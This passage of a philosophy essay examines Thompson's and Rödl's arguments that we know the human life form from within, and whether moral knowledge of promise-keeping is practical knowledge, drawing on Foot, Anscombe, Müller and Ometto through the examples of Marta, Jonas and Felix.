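The argument now depends on whether hunger must belong to an animal's kind. This is plausible, because hunger involves needing food, and what an animal needs depends on how its kind lives. Adult mayflies, for example, do not feed, so if one had a strange sensation in its gut, we would have little reason to call it hunger.

Pain is a harder case. If a mutation produced the first animal that ever felt pain, and its parents could not feel any, then according to Thompson's principle what this animal felt was not pain, because pain had no place in the life of its kind. It seems strange that an animal's relatives could settle whether it was in pain.

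A defender could say that the animal was the first bearer of a new life form. Thompson leaves room for this in a note, where he says he is not sure that a life form must have more than one bearer, although he denies that there could be a "logically private" form, one that only a single organism could ever have. But this reply saves the principle by weakening the conclusion. If an individual with a new capacity can have a new life form, then my pain shows me that pain belongs to my form, but not that anyone else has that form. Thompson accepts that I could doubt whether my life form has any other bearers. So what I know from within is a fact about the form, and I need observation to know that other people share it.

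Someone could also agree that these capacities belong to the kind, but for reasons that nobody can discover by reflection. In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan describes two histories behind an ordinary man's thoughts. Natural selection preserved the genes that gave him a brain capable of developing such thoughts, and he formed his concepts in contact with the things he thinks about, such as his wife. The swamp duplicate has neither history. If this sort of history is what connects an individual's capacities with its kind, then I can learn something about human beings from my hunger, but only if I already know some biology.

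Thompson therefore needs me to be able to see the connection just by understanding what hunger is. His best support for this is the claim he began with, that every description of something as alive depends on its life form. Anyone not convinced by that claim has little reason to accept the argument from hunger.

The argument also works in only one direction. Some people are born unable to feel pain. A woman with this condition can't conclude from her own case either that pain has a place in human life or that it doesn't. She has to learn about human pain from other people, as an outside observer would. Someone with a migraine knows about her pain as directly as anyone does, but migraines are hardly part of how the human being lives, so she can conclude only that human beings are able to feel pain.

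### Why the results are so thin

Thompson admits that his examples are in some respects "recherché". We can infer from them that human beings hunger, feel pain, think and act intentionally, but not what we eat or how many teeth we have, let alone whether we ought to keep our promises.

The method is to ask what must be true of my kind for me to be hungry at all, and the answer is only that hunger has a place in its life. If I start from something more specific, such as a craving for liquorice, I may well be relying on a peculiarity of mine or of my upbringing. The argument is therefore safest when its conclusions are most general, but those conclusions are also true of many other animals.

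These conclusions can still set a standard. Thompson's rule lets us infer from "the human being feels pain" and "this woman does not feel pain" that she has a defect. This judgment seems right, since people with her condition injure themselves without noticing. But Foot would want to know what pain does for human beings before she called its absence a defect, and we learn that by observing what happens to people who lack it.

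Thompson ends his paper by adapting a remark of Frege's about numbers to say that the human form is "utterly transparent" to our thoughts and intelligences. This claim goes well beyond his argument. People who understand numbers can go on proving new theorems about them, but we soon reach the limit of what we can learn about human life by reflecting on hunger and pain.

A few thin facts are enough for Thompson's stated purpose, though. He says at the start that he will offer no positive argument for naturalism, only defend it against certain objections. At the end he claims to have made an opening for it, "however narrow it may be". A single general fact that we know from within refutes the claim that all knowledge of our life form comes from observation. Critics can then no longer assume that a theory based on human nature must get its content from biology.

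### After the obstacle

Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism* describes how later naturalists have used this idea to answer critics. Critics such as Scott Woodcock and Chrisoula Andreou argue that the theory relies on an outdated picture of human nature, and that a scientific one would turn the virtues into whatever traits help people survive and reproduce. Naturalists reply that some of what we know about human nature does not come from science, partly because we think of our own life form through a first-person concept.

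But this reply leads other critics to doubt that the theory is a form of naturalism. Jay Odenbaugh, for example, takes ethical naturalism to be the view that the sciences can study moral properties. Moosavi answers that naturalism is a view about what moral facts are, and that it doesn't require us to learn them through science. This fits Thompson's example of the camera, where the man and the onlooker know the same process in different ways. Eckert (2025) still defends Foot and Thompson against the older complaint that they ignore the gap between scientific and moral knowledge.

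Shortt raises a problem that remains even if Thompson is right so far. It comes from McDowell, who imagines a wolf that has acquired reason. The wolf knows that he is a wolf and that wolves need to hunt together, but he also notices that he can pretend to help and still eat his share. He can't infer what he should do from what he knows about wolves, just as we can't infer how many teeth a particular hockey player has from the fact that humans have thirty-two. Shortt points out that the wolf could know from within what wolves need and still see no reason to join the hunt. By Thompson's rule he would be a defective wolf, but he could accept that and go on shirking.

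Thoughts about oneself lead to action. If I realize that a bear is coming towards me, I run. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan argues that such thoughts are distinctive because of the part they play in a person's psychology, not because of the way they refer. If she is right, then even if *human* refers in the way Thompson says, its likeness to "I" doesn't explain why the thought that humans keep their promises should lead anyone to keep one.

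Thompson suggests that moral knowledge might be practical knowledge, like an agent's knowledge of her own action. The argument from hunger gives this suggestion little support, because knowing that I am hungry does not make me hungry.

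## How does Rödl connect acting for a reason with knowing one's form of life?

Intentional actions seem to depend much more closely than hunger does on the agent's knowledge of them, and Sebastian Rödl starts from this knowledge in *Self-Consciousness* (2007). He argues that someone who acts for a reason, and knows what she is doing, thereby also knows something about the form of life she shares. He worked out the argument in long conversations with Thompson, and in the German edition, *Selbstbewußtsein*, Rödl (2011) writes that he will not be able to say of any worthwhile thought the book may contain that it isn't Thompson's. But his argument has a different starting point from Thompson's and different difficulties.

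### Knowing something by being it

When Oedipus declared the murderer of Laius an outcast, he was talking about himself but did not know it. Rödl uses the story to distinguish thinking about someone who happens to be me from thinking about myself as myself, which I express with the word "I". He calls the ability to do the second self-consciousness and asks what kind of knowledge it involves.

We know most things because they affect us. I can tell that a tomato is ripe by looking at it, and it would have been just as ripe if I hadn't looked. Rödl calls such knowledge "receptive". He thinks I know my own actions and beliefs in another way, which he calls "spontaneous" because the knowledge comes from my own thinking. I know what I am doing by settling what to do, and I know what I believe by settling what to believe. If you ask whether I believe it will rain, I think about the weather rather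 than examine my mind. According to the philosopher Béatrice Longuenesse, who reviewed the book, settling what to do and settling what to believe are the only two ways Rödl recognizes of knowing something just by being it. Thompson's safest example, hunger, is neither an action nor a belief, so on her reading neither way covers it.

Rödl says that my first-person knowledge of what I am doing is "the same reality as my doing it" (2007, quoted in Conant and Mulder 2024, *Reading Rödl*). This goes further than Anscombe's claim that an agent's knowledge helps to make her action what it is. Rödl means that a person's thinking about what to do can take the form of a movement of her legs along a street, not that walking takes place inside the head.

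The being I know in this way is therefore material. Rödl agrees with Descartes that every thought with "I" in it includes the knowledge that I am a thinker, but he sees no reason to conclude that the thinker is anything other than a living body. He calls his view a "true materialism" and takes up Karl Marx's complaint that earlier materialists treated the material world only as something to look at and overlooked human activity. For Rödl, their mistake was to assume that we can know material things only by being affected by them.

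Starting from action gives Rödl an advantage over Thompson, who had to persuade a follower of Descartes that thinking is a life process. If I know that I am walking, I already know something about a moving body. The follower of Descartes can still say that he knows only that he is trying to walk, so Rödl needs Anscombe's argument that what an agent does and what happens are the same thing when all goes well.

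Rödl also qualifies Anscombe's later claim that "I" does not refer to anything, a claim that would have ruined Thompson's argument. As Longuenesse explains, Rödl agrees with Anscombe that "I" does not refer the way "this tomato" does, through a relation in which the thing affects the speaker. But he holds that there is another way of referring to a thing, which depends on being that thing.

### Causes that work by being understood

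Suppose Marta is walking to the station to catch a train to her sister, who is ill. On the way, pollen makes her sneeze, as it would have whether or not she knew about it. But the visit is her reason for walking to the station only if she thinks it makes walking there the thing to do. The cause of her action therefore includes her understanding of that cause, and she can tell us why she is walking without having to investigate.

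Many philosophers distinguish the reasons that explain an action from the reasons that justify it. A man's tiredness, for example, may explain why he shouts at his children without justifying it. Rödl objects that if these were two separate kinds of reason, I could not learn what I am doing by thinking about what to do. I would have to decide what was best and then find out which of my thoughts or feelings had moved me. He therefore proposes a single concept. A reason is a cause that explains an action by showing that it is right, or fits a rational order, and it works so that the fit is no accident. In *Self-Consciousness*, a short review of the book, Godelek also stresses that we know our actions in the first person because explaining why we do something and showing it to be good go together.

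The condition about accidents excludes cases like this one. A host wants his guests to leave, and the wish makes him so nervous that he drops a tray of glasses. The guests take the hint and go. His wish caused him to drop the tray, but it was not his reason for dropping it. In Rödl's terms, it was an accident that what the wish caused also served the wish. By contrast, it is no accident that Marta's walk serves her visit, because she sees that it does.

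People often act for bad reasons, which is the obvious difficulty for Rödl's view. The man in Anscombe's example who pumps poisoned water into a house has a reason for pumping, but it doesn't justify his action. Rödl accepts this but denies that it shows there are two concepts of a reason. He could treat a bad reason as Thompson treats a broken tentacle, which we can recognize as broken only because we know what tentacles do. We understand the poisoner because he sees something to be gained by pumping, so his action has a defective form of what we find in good actions. This answer is reasonable, but it means that Rödl cannot get the standard for good reasons from a survey of the reasons people have, so he has to say what the rational order is.

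Rödl's claim that thinking about what to do ends in an action, and not just a decision, also faces a problem. Suppose Marta works out that she should leave now, but a stroke paralyses her before she takes a step. She has reasoned well but hasn't acted. Brunero explains in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* that critics use such cases to argue that this reasoning ends in an intention, or in a belief about what one has reason to do. If the stroke came when she was halfway there, Rödl could say that she was walking to the station until it stopped her. It is harder to say this when she hasn't moved, because her reasoning seems complete. Rödl would do better to claim only that the reasoning ends in action when nothing interferes.

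*Action as the Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* (2018) criticizes Rödl on different grounds, which apply even if we grant his main theses. Rödl makes the conclusion of practical reasoning both a thought and a movement, hoping to explain at once why the reasoning is practical and why it is rational. According to the paper, he still treats the reasoning as practical only because of the conclusion it reaches. Someone might want more than this because Marta goes on thinking about what to do while she walks, for instance when she chooses between the underpass and the crossing, and this thinking seems to be part of acting well.

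### Reaching the station and staying healthy

Marta's end of reaching the station is finite, because she has nothing more to do to achieve it once she gets there. Health is an infinite end in Rödl's sense. A morning run may be good for her health, but no number of runs completes the task of being healthy. Justice is also an infinite end, and it remains Marta's end after she has paid back a loan.

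A finite end explains why someone takes the means to it. A woman walks to the station to catch the train, and she catches the train to visit her sister. But the end doesn't explain why she pursues it rather than another. She could have stayed at home and painted the fence, which would have given her a reason to buy paint just as the visit gives her a reason to catch the train. To explain why she visits her sister, we need something that counts in favour of the visit and isn't finished when the visit is over, such as caring for the people close to her.

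Rödl argues, in Longuenesse's summary, that desires are changing states and so cannot give a process of reasoning its unity. On this view, it isn't enough to say that Marta simply wanted to visit her sister more than she wanted to paint the fence. She passes a bakery on her twenty-minute walk to the station. If she is walking only because this is what she wants most at the moment, the smell of fresh bread could make her stop at any time, and she would reach the station only by luck. Her reasoning would be just as unstable. At breakfast she concluded from her wish to see her sister that she should catch the 9.40, but if the wish fades by nine o'clock, the conclusion loses its support. Yet we think that she is following one line of thought all morning, and that she would owe an explanation if she gave up the visit for a bun.

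This is a good argument against passing desires, but some desires last for years. Marta may have wanted her sister to be well since they were children. Rödl could agree and say that such a concern is already an infinite end, because no single visit satisfies it. But then he needs another reason to deny that infinite ends are just long-lasting desires, since a taste for jazz can last a lifetime too. His best reason is that Marta can ask whether she should go on caring about her sister, and "I always have" is not an answer, because she wants to know whether there is something good about caring.

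### From Marta's legs to her life form

Infinite ends can also conflict. If Marta's sister has flu, a visit from Marta is good for her sister but bad for Marta's own health. If Marta had only a list of infinite ends, she would again have no reason to act on one rather than another. Rödl therefore thinks these ends must belong to a single order, which he calls an "objective life form". It is objective because it doesn't depend on what Marta happens to want. When she asks what to do, she is asking what someone who lives this kind of life does in her situation.

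The whole structure of her action looks like this:

| What Marta is doing or pursuing | What it explains | What completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping off the kerb | Why her leg moves as it does | Reaching the road |
| Walking to the station | Why she steps off the kerb | Arriving at the station |
| Visiting her sister | Why she walks to the station | The end of the visit |
| Caring for the people close to her | Why she visits her sister | Nothing |
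| Living a human life | Why care has the place it has among her ends | Nothing |

If the trains aren't running, Marta no longer has any reason to walk to the station, but she still has the same reason to visit her sister, so she takes a bus. If her sister phones to say that she would rather sleep, Marta gives up the visit and may send soup to show she cares. In both cases a more general end explains why she abandons a particular one and what she does instead.

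Now suppose a child falls off his bicycle in front of her, and she stops to help and misses the train. She may want to see her sister as much as ever, and she still thinks people should care for their families, but she sees that an injured child comes first. On Rödl's view, she can see this because she understands how helping strangers and caring for relatives fit together in a human life. She can understand this without having a theory about it or even using the word "human". Living a human life is the order in which ends such as health and friendship have their places, not a further goal that she weighs against them.

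As Longuenesse explains, Rödl connects this order with freedom. A living thing acts under its own laws when those laws follow from its nature, as an owl does when it hunts by night. Human beings are free in a stronger sense, because they also represent these laws to themselves in thoughts about what to do. Rödl holds that to represent the order in this way is also to endorse it. Marta's knowledge of her life form is therefore part of her understanding of why she is walking to the station.

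This offers a response to McDowell's rational wolf, who knows that wolves need to hunt together but sees no reason to join in. On Rödl's account, the order that the wolf knows from within is the one he reasons from, so if he knows an order in this sense, he has a reason to act. If he reasons only about how to get his share of the meat, his belief that wolves need to hunt together is so far just natural history, like a biologist's. But this only moves the difficulty, because we still need to know why the order the wolf reasons from should be the one that describes how wolves live.

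### Two routes to a life form

Thompson begins with how we represent living things such as jellyfish, and reaches human life through facts like my own hunger. Rödl begins with what it is to act for a reason, and reaches the idea of a life form by asking what Marta must understand to know why she is acting. His argument doesn't depend on looking at jellyfish, or on whether a sensation like hunger must belong to an animal's kind.

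Thompson shows me something about human hunger that plainly concerns a living species, but it is thin and doesn't help me decide what to do. The knowledge Rödl describes is practical from the beginning, because it concerns the order in which Marta finds her reasons. He argues that her ends need some kind of unity, which he calls a life form. But it is less clear that this unity is a life form in Thompson's sense, something that has a natural history and that a biologist could describe.

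The difference also affects what Marta can learn about other people. Thompson's concept leaves room for doubt about whether anyone else shares her life form. Rödl thinks she knows other people as subject to the same order as herself, and he gives a separate account of how she knows this.

### Does the unity of ends have to be a life form?

One might look for the unity of Marta's ends in reason itself, as Johann Gottlieb Fichte did. Fichte, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant, used "I" for reason in general, an activity that is its own end, and distinguished it from any individual self. In *The Thought of a Principle*, Bruno argues that Rödl borrows much from Fichte but leaves out this foundation. Rödl describes an order of reason within which people can address one another, but Bruno thinks he doesn't explain what makes that order possible. Without a single source, Fichte's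 conditions for the exercise of freedom would be an arbitrary collection.

Bruno mainly criticizes Rödl's treatment of the relation between "I" and "you", but his complaint also applies to Marta's ends. If Rödl can't say where the order of those ends comes from, it might be only a list he has named. If he says, with Fichte, that it comes from reason in general, then intelligent creatures on another planet would share it, and he would not need to mention the human way of living. Thompson faced the same difficulty over the concept *thinker*.

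Rödl's best reply is that reason in general doesn't provide enough ends to live by. A mind without a body would have no health to look after. Creatures that never fell ill would have no reason to sit with the sick, and creatures whose parents left their eggs unguarded might have no families to care for. Perhaps any rational being should act consistently and respect other rational beings, but Marta could not work out from this alone why she should take the 9.40 to see her sister. Her ends make sense in the life of an animal that falls ill, grows up slowly and depends on others.

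This reply seems right about where the ends come from, but it is less successful as an argument about what unites them. Marta might have a plan of life in which her sister comes before her work and her work before her garden. Or she might have learned from her community which duties come first, and people elsewhere might rank them differently. Rödl can say that she can ask whether her plan is good, or whether her community is right, and that she can't answer by citing the plan or the custom again. But if she answers by thinking about what human beings need, she may still find several reasonable ways to rank her ends. The human life form would then limit the plans she could reasonably adopt without settling which one she should adopt.

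It is also doubtful that every action needs such a complete order behind it. Anscombe allowed that someone who acts intentionally may answer the question "Why?" with "for no particular reason". If Marta has a free afternoon and could equally well paint the fence or visit a friend, she may just pick one and still act intentionally. Rödl could answer that picking makes sense only for someone who usually has reasons and can see that this time they are evenly balanced. That would support a weaker and more plausible claim, that acting for reasons requires some understanding of how one's ends fit together. But this claim doesn't imply that there is always an answer to why an agent pursues one end and not another.

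### Can a life form be a cause?

Longuenesse's objection concerns the last row of the table, the life form itself. Rödl holds that the order of reason is the ultimate cause of what people do. Other philosophers, such as Robert Brandom and Richard Moran, say that only attitudes or states of mind are causes. On their view, Marta's concern for her sister causes her walk, while the order explains why the concern is a good reason for it. Rödl answers by comparing the order with a law of nature. If we ask why a glass broke, we may be told that glass is brittle, which is a general truth about glass and not an event. Longuenesse thinks Rödl is using "cause" in two senses, and that not everything that answers a "Why?" question is a cause.

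Her objection succeeds if "cause" means something like the knock that broke the glass. But Rödl can use the older sense in which Aquinas called practical knowledge the cause of what it understands. The order would then be a cause because it makes Marta's steps parts of a visit to her sister, somewhat as the umbrella jelly's life makes certain tissues its reproductive organs. This sense is useful, but it leaves open whether something else, such as processes in Marta's brain, fully explains why her legs move.

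Rödl argues that giving up the concept of action, as some people suggest science may force us to do, would be "logical self-annihilation", because it would destroy one of the sources of our power to think "I". Longuenesse answers that we might be unable to do without the concepts of action and "I" even if they were only necessary illusions, or ways of presenting facts that science can explain in other terms. She grants that Rödl may have shown that these concepts are indispensable to our life form, but doubts that he has ruled out an explanation of the life form itself by natural laws.

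Rödl can point out that a scientist who gives such an explanation is weighing evidence and deciding what to write, so she relies on the concepts she proposes to explain away. This shows that she can't consistently stop thinking of herself as an agent, but her explanation could still be true, so the objection stands. Rödl himself soon had doubts about the idea of a life form that we know in acting. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Rödl 2024) lists a 2010 essay whose title translates as "Practical Knowledge of the Human Life Form: A Contradiction?" He later rejected natural goodness altogether.

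## Can moral knowledge be practical knowledge of human life?

Suppose Marta promises her neighbour Jonas that she will water his tomatoes while he is abroad. A naturalist wants to say that when Marta knows she should do it, she also knows something about the human life form, namely that the human being keeps her promises. But Marta can't learn this the way she learns from her own hunger that human beings get hungry. If she reflects on a promise she has kept, she can conclude that human beings can make and keep promises. Her cousin Felix, who breaks his word whenever it benefits him, can conclude in the same way that human beings can break promises. Both are right, but Marta can't learn from either conclusion whether she should water the tomatoes.

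Thompson compares moral knowledge with what the man with the camera knows about his own action. The man's knowledge helps to make his action what it is, and ethical knowledge likewise "goes to constitute the form of life in question". Human beings would then be promise-keepers partly because they know they should keep their promises. Felix is not a counterexample, because Thompson is describing what is characteristic of human beings. Some people lack part of this knowledge, as some lack a tooth, and others have it but don't act on it.

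The proposal fits promises well in one respect. A dog that waits at the gate every evening isn't keeping a promise, because it has no idea of having given its word. A species could live by promises only if its members generally understood that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. But the same is true of duelling. Two men are fighting a duel only if they take its rules to give them reasons, such as a reason to fire back once the other has fired. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, recall that Foot used this example, and that we can reject the practice as foolish. So people's knowledge of what counts as a reason can help make a practice what it is, even if the practice is bad. A naturalist still has to show that promising belongs to a sound human life and duelling does not.

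### Why people need promises

Anscombe argues for promising in *On Promising and its Justice* (1969) by asking how human beings can get one another to do things. You can make a man fall over by pushing him, but you can't push his hand so that it writes a letter or mixes concrete. You can give him an order if you have authority over him, or threaten him or offer him a reward if you have power over him. If he loves you, he may do what you ask. But few people have authority over everyone whose help they need. Few can hurt or help others without harming themselves, or inspire that much affection. Jonas has no authority or power over his neighbour Marta, and she is only moderately fond of him. He needs some way for her to bind herself to water his tomatoes, so that he can count on it.

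Anscombe calls promising necessary in a sense she takes from Aristotle, in which something is necessary if some good can't exist or come about without it. Aucouturier (2025), in *Anscombe, Foot and Wittgenstein*, explains this sense with Anscombe's example of a wartime poster for railway passengers that read, "Is your journey really necessary?" A passenger could answer yes even if nothing was forcing them to travel. Vogler (2020), in *Aristotelian Necessity*, quotes Aquinas's example of a man who has to sail to Aegina to get some money, though he can live without making the trip. According to Vogler, Foot named this kind of necessity after Aristotle.

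Anscombe thinks people need to give undertakings often and to treat them as binding once given. If everyone said "I promise" and then felt free to do as they liked, Jonas would be no better off.

Foot adopts the argument and treats promise-keeping as good in a human being in the way that strong roots are good in an oak. She quotes the philosopher Peter Geach's slogan that "men need virtues as bees need stings." The slogan also helps with an objection. If Marta lets the tomatoes die, the practice of promising will survive, so human beings don't seem to need her to keep this promise. But a hive can also survive with one stingless bee, and that bee is still defective, because what the life of the kind requires sets a standard for each member.

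A subtler opponent might say that human beings need only a policy of keeping promises except when they can break them profitably and in secret. Jonas's situation suggests an answer. He needs a promise from Marta because he will be abroad and can't check on her. If she were disposed to keep promises only under supervision, he couldn't rely on her promise while he was away, which is when he needs it.

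Promising is an unusually favourable case for this kind of argument. *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue* (Settegast 2019), a review of a 2018 collection on Foot, describes two doubts that Anselm Müller raises there. The absolute ban on murder may have a value, which Anscombe called "mystical", beyond anything it does for human life. And human lives are so varied and complex that it may be impossible to show that people need any particular moral rule. Vogler points out that Anscombe later insisted that this kind of necessity can't account for crucial parts of ethics. So even if the argument succeeds for promises, a naturalist can't assume that it extends to the rest of morality.

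### Felix agrees and does nothing

Felix may accept everything so far. As Aucouturier explains, Anscombe argued in a 1958 essay that anyone who orders potatoes and has them delivered owes the grocer the money in normal circumstances. Felix can agree that he owes it, and that human beings need one another to pay their debts. Like McDowell's wolf, he can even agree that he is defective, and still ask why he should pay.

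Foot thinks his question can mean only two things. He may want to know what is wrong with not paying, in which case Anscombe's argument is the answer. Or he may accept that a good human being pays and ask why he should do what is good. Foot replies that he is then asking for a reason to act rationally, and that no further reason can be given. She relies on the guise of the good, the thesis that anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in the action. Human beings, Foot writes, "go for what they see as good".

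Müller objects that Foot has given Felix reasons to believe that he ought to pay, but no reason to pay. Settegast explains that Müller is troubled less by Foot's step from facts to an "ought" than by her step from believing that one ought to do something to being committed to doing it. Jennifer Frey has a similar worry, which Hlobil and Nieswandt set out as an argument. It is part of the nature of moral judgments to produce or prevent action. Judgments about what is naturally good for a species don't have this function, since a botanist's judgment about roots doesn't lead her to do anything in particular. So judgments of natural goodness are not moral judgments.

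Ometto traces Foot's mistake to two senses of the word "good" (*Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, in Kietzmann's 2023 collection of essays on Müller, *Teleological Structures in Human Life*). "Good" can mean "the thing to do". In this sense the guise of the good applies even to Felix, because if he keeps the money intentionally, he must see keeping it as the thing to do. But nothing follows from this about how he should decide what to do. "Good" can also mean "naturally good for a human being". If people always acted on what they judged good in this sense, Foot would have her connection between human nature and action, but Felix shows that they don't.

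Foot might answer that acting on such judgments is itself characteristic of human beings, and that Felix is defective in this respect as well. Ometto thinks this would make us too much like rabbits. Rabbits eat carrots, and this helps to explain why a particular rabbit is heading for a particular carrot, but the rabbit doesn't know the explanation and doesn't need to. If human wills simply tended to follow beliefs about human nature, Marta might read Anscombe's essay and then find herself walking towards the tomatoes with a watering can, unable to see the connection. She would have no answer to the question "Why are you doing that?", so this could not be how she acts intentionally.

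### Two ways to reason about the tomatoes

If Marta acted on her knowledge of the human species, she might reason like this:

1. Human beings keep their promises.
2. I am a human being.
3. I promised Jonas that I would water his tomatoes.
4. So I'll water them.

By Thompson's rule, the first three lines imply that Marta will be defective if she doesn't water the tomatoes. Müller's point is that she could believe this and still stay indoors. It would also be an odd reason for watering them. If Jonas thanked her and she told him that human life depends on people like her keeping their promises, he might wonder whether she had forgotten that she made her promise to him.

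Müller thinks she should reason like this:

1. I promised Jonas that I would water his tomatoes.
2. So I'll water them.

For Müller, "One should keep one's promises" expresses how Marta reasons, and she doesn't need it as a further premise. The same is true of reasoning about facts. Someone who knows that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, can conclude that the match is off without another premise stating that this is a good way to reason. If she needed that premise, she would need yet another to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on for ever. Lewis Carroll described this regress in a story about Achilles and a tortoise, and Hlobil and Nieswandt use it to defend Foot.

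People learn to reason straight from the promise long before they have any theory of human life. Anscombe describes a game in which players pile up their hands, and the player with the bottom hand has to pull it out and put it on top. If a small child pulls her hand out too soon, the adults tell her she can't do that yet, and at first physically stop her. Gradually she learns to stop herself. Aucouturier explains that, for Anscombe, this kind of training can teach a child the idea of a rule in one setting and the idea of a promise in another. Marta could have learned this way that she "has to" water the tomatoes, without ever asking what promises do for human beings.

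Müller's version of Marta's reasoning is much closer to how an honest person thinks. But it doesn't mention human beings, so a naturalist has to explain why Marta's knowledge has anything to do with the human life form.

### Knowledge that comes with being human

Müller answers that human beings who develop well come to reason in this way by nature. He compares them to baby sea turtles, which need the sea and have an instinct to head for it. Human beings likewise need to rely on one another, and as they grow up they come to recognize a promise as a reason. Following Aquinas, Müller calls the natural disposition to grasp such basic principles *synderesis*. The knowledge itself is connatural, meaning that people have it by sharing in human nature and don't infer it from anything else. When Marta says "One should keep one's promises", she expresses from within what a natural history would record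 as "the human being keeps her promises". These would be two forms of knowledge of one thing, like the man's and the onlooker's in Thompson's kitchen.

Müller therefore no longer tries to give Felix a reason for keeping promises. Instead he asks, "Really? You don't know? Not even dimly?" The question probably won't make Felix pay the grocer, but it is fair, because he is furious when other people break their promises to him.

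Ometto points out another attraction of Müller's view. Someone who wants tomatoes has an obvious reason to water the plants, because watering helps her get them. It is harder to see why a promise made last week should be a reason today, since keeping it needn't bring about any further good. On Müller's account, both are simply sound ways for human beings to reason, so he doesn't have to explain the promise as a means to something else.

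Frey holds a similar view and argues that people must have some knowledge of this kind. Practical reasoning mainly finds means to ends, so it can't begin unless someone already wants something. According to Settegast, Frey follows Aquinas in taking the basic ends to include health, family, friendship and virtue, and she holds that no one can doubt them without making practical thought unintelligible. Frey argues that our inclination towards these ends depends on our already knowing that they are good, not the other way round.

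Frey's argument shows at most that reasoning about what to do has to start somewhere. It doesn't show that such reasoning has to start from keeping promises, or that everyone has to start from the same place. Felix wants to be healthy and is fond of his friends. He thinks clearly about how to stay well and keep his friends happy, and he cheats strangers. His practical thought is unattractive but perfectly intelligible. Frey could say that he doesn't really understand friendship if he sees no value in honesty, but she would need a separate argument for that.

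Micah Lott (2012), in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form*, compares moral knowledge to the know-how of a craftsperson. He is answering critics who think it naive, given the findings of empirical research, to suppose that justice is naturally good. He replies that we know which human actions are good through a practical understanding, which people have because they are wise, not because they are scientists. The comparison with craft is helpful because a carpenter's know-how guides her work and can also be mistaken. Her chair will fall apart if she is wrong about how long to leave the glue before putting weight on it.

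But the carpenter already wants a chair that holds together, and she can see how the glue helps. It is much less clear what corresponds to the chair in Marta's case. It can't be healthy tomatoes, because a hailstorm could destroy them after she had kept her promise perfectly. If we say that she is making a good human life, then she needs some idea of what such a life is like before she can tell whether keeping promises helps to make one.

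### What does Marta know?

Ometto raises this question as an objection to Müller and Frey. They say that Marta knows something when she says "One should keep one's promises", and presumably she knows that keeping promises is good. But "good" still has the two meanings that caused problems for Foot, and Ometto argues that they also cause problems for Müller and Frey.

Suppose Marta knows that keeping promises is naturally good for human beings. As Frey herself stresses, what is naturally good for a species doesn't depend on anyone's knowing it. Oaks needed strong roots before there were any botanists. So Marta's knowledge doesn't make it true that promise-keeping belongs to human life, and it isn't what commits her to keeping her own promises. Because she has developed well, she would be inclined to water the tomatoes as promised even without this knowledge, and she would become aware of that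 inclination much as she becomes aware that she is hungry. This is the kind of self-knowledge Thompson started with, and it isn't practical knowledge.

Müller could reply that it is no accident that Marta's inclinations fit what human beings need, because both belong to human nature. But this is equally true of the baby turtle, which has no idea why it is crawling towards the sea. If human nature gave Marta her commitment in the same way, the explanation would be hidden from her. Reading that human inclinations generally tend towards what is good for human beings would give her one more belief about the species, but she still wouldn't see what was good about keeping her word to Jonas.

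Now suppose Marta knows only that she is committed to keeping her promises. This is much more like practical knowledge, because thinking that she should keep them is part of being committed to keeping them. But Felix knows in the same way that he is committed to breaking promises when it benefits him. If "good" means only "what I am committed to", then Felix is as right as Marta. She would then have to regard her commitment as a brute fact about herself and couldn't think of it as the right answer to the question of what to do about a promise.

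This problem doesn't arise when Marta fills her watering can. She sees some good in filling the can as a means to watering the tomatoes, because she sees some good in watering them. She can't defend promise-keeping in this way unless she treats it as a means to something else, which is what Müller wanted to avoid. Ometto concludes that single actions are a poor model for moral knowledge. We understand how someone can see a single action as good only because we assume she already sees some good in her more general commitments.

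Müller might protest that Marta doesn't have to think of promise-keeping as good. She just reasons from promises to actions, and in doing so she leads an honest life. Ometto answers that nobody can reason in a certain way without taking it to be sound, so we can still ask how Marta can take her way of reasoning as sound and Felix's as unsound.

The dilemma depends on a difference between actions and moral principles that is hard to deny. Until Marta decides whether to water the tomatoes or weed her own garden, there is no fact about which she is doing. Her decision settles that, but it doesn't settle whether it is right to keep promises, because if it did, she could never be wrong about it. Thompson asked what could be said against the idea of practical knowledge of moral norms, and Ometto has given him a serious answer.

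### Does she need to know why she is right?

Hlobil and Nieswandt defend Foot in a way that also bears on Ometto's question. They distinguish Marta's reason for watering the tomatoes, which is that she promised, from the explanation of why that is a reason. The explanation is that human beings need to act on promises to live well together, and Marta can act well without knowing it. Similarly, people often make good inferences in mathematics that they couldn't prove to be valid.

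On this view, it doesn't matter that Felix can understand the explanation and remain unmoved. Foot thinks he is irrational, and people sometimes carry on even when they know they are being irrational. He might try to step back, as McDowell says reason allows us to do, and ask why human nature should have any authority over him. If he is asking for a further reason to keep his promise, he can demand a reason for that one too, and no answer will ever satisfy him. He may instead want evidence that a promise is a reason, and Hlobil and Nieswandt think it is fine to answer that request with facts about human beings.

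This is a good defence of Foot, because it shows that she never needed Marta to reason from "I am a human being". But Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that judgments about the human life form are not practical judgments, and say only that such judgments matter to moral theory. Marta would then know what to do about a promise, while the theorist would know the fact about human life that makes her right. This gives up Thompson's hope that Marta's own knowledge would be knowledge of that fact.

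The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. Few people meet someone who seriously rejects the ordinary rules of inference, but Marta has met Felix, and if she reads Plato she will find Callicles arguing that people like Felix live as human beings should. Once she has heard a case for breaking promises, she can reasonably want some idea of why she is right to keep them.

Foot thinks she can have one. In a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, Foot says that a human being can and should understand why there is reason to keep a promise. She adds that this isn't hard, because we all know enough to say, "How could we get on without justice?" This suggests a better reply to Ometto. Marta has been on both sides of promises. She has waited at a café for someone who had promised to come and didn't, and she has gone on holiday without worrying because a friend had promised to look after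 the house. So she understands, as someone who depends on promises, what they are good for. This understanding is more than an awareness of her own commitment, and she didn't get it by studying a species. She can therefore see something good in keeping her word to Jonas, even though her reason for watering the tomatoes is simply that she promised.

Felix has had much the same experiences, so Müller is entitled to ask him whether he doesn't know, at least dimly. But this reply has two limits. First, Marta learned some of what she knows by seeing what happens when people let one another down, so it isn't free of observation in the way Thompson wanted. Second, Felix can admit that he depends on other people's promises and conclude only that other people should keep them. To answer him, Marta has to hold that Jonas has the same claim on her as she has on her friend. This is already a thought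 about justice, so her experience of needing promises can't be all that she knows.

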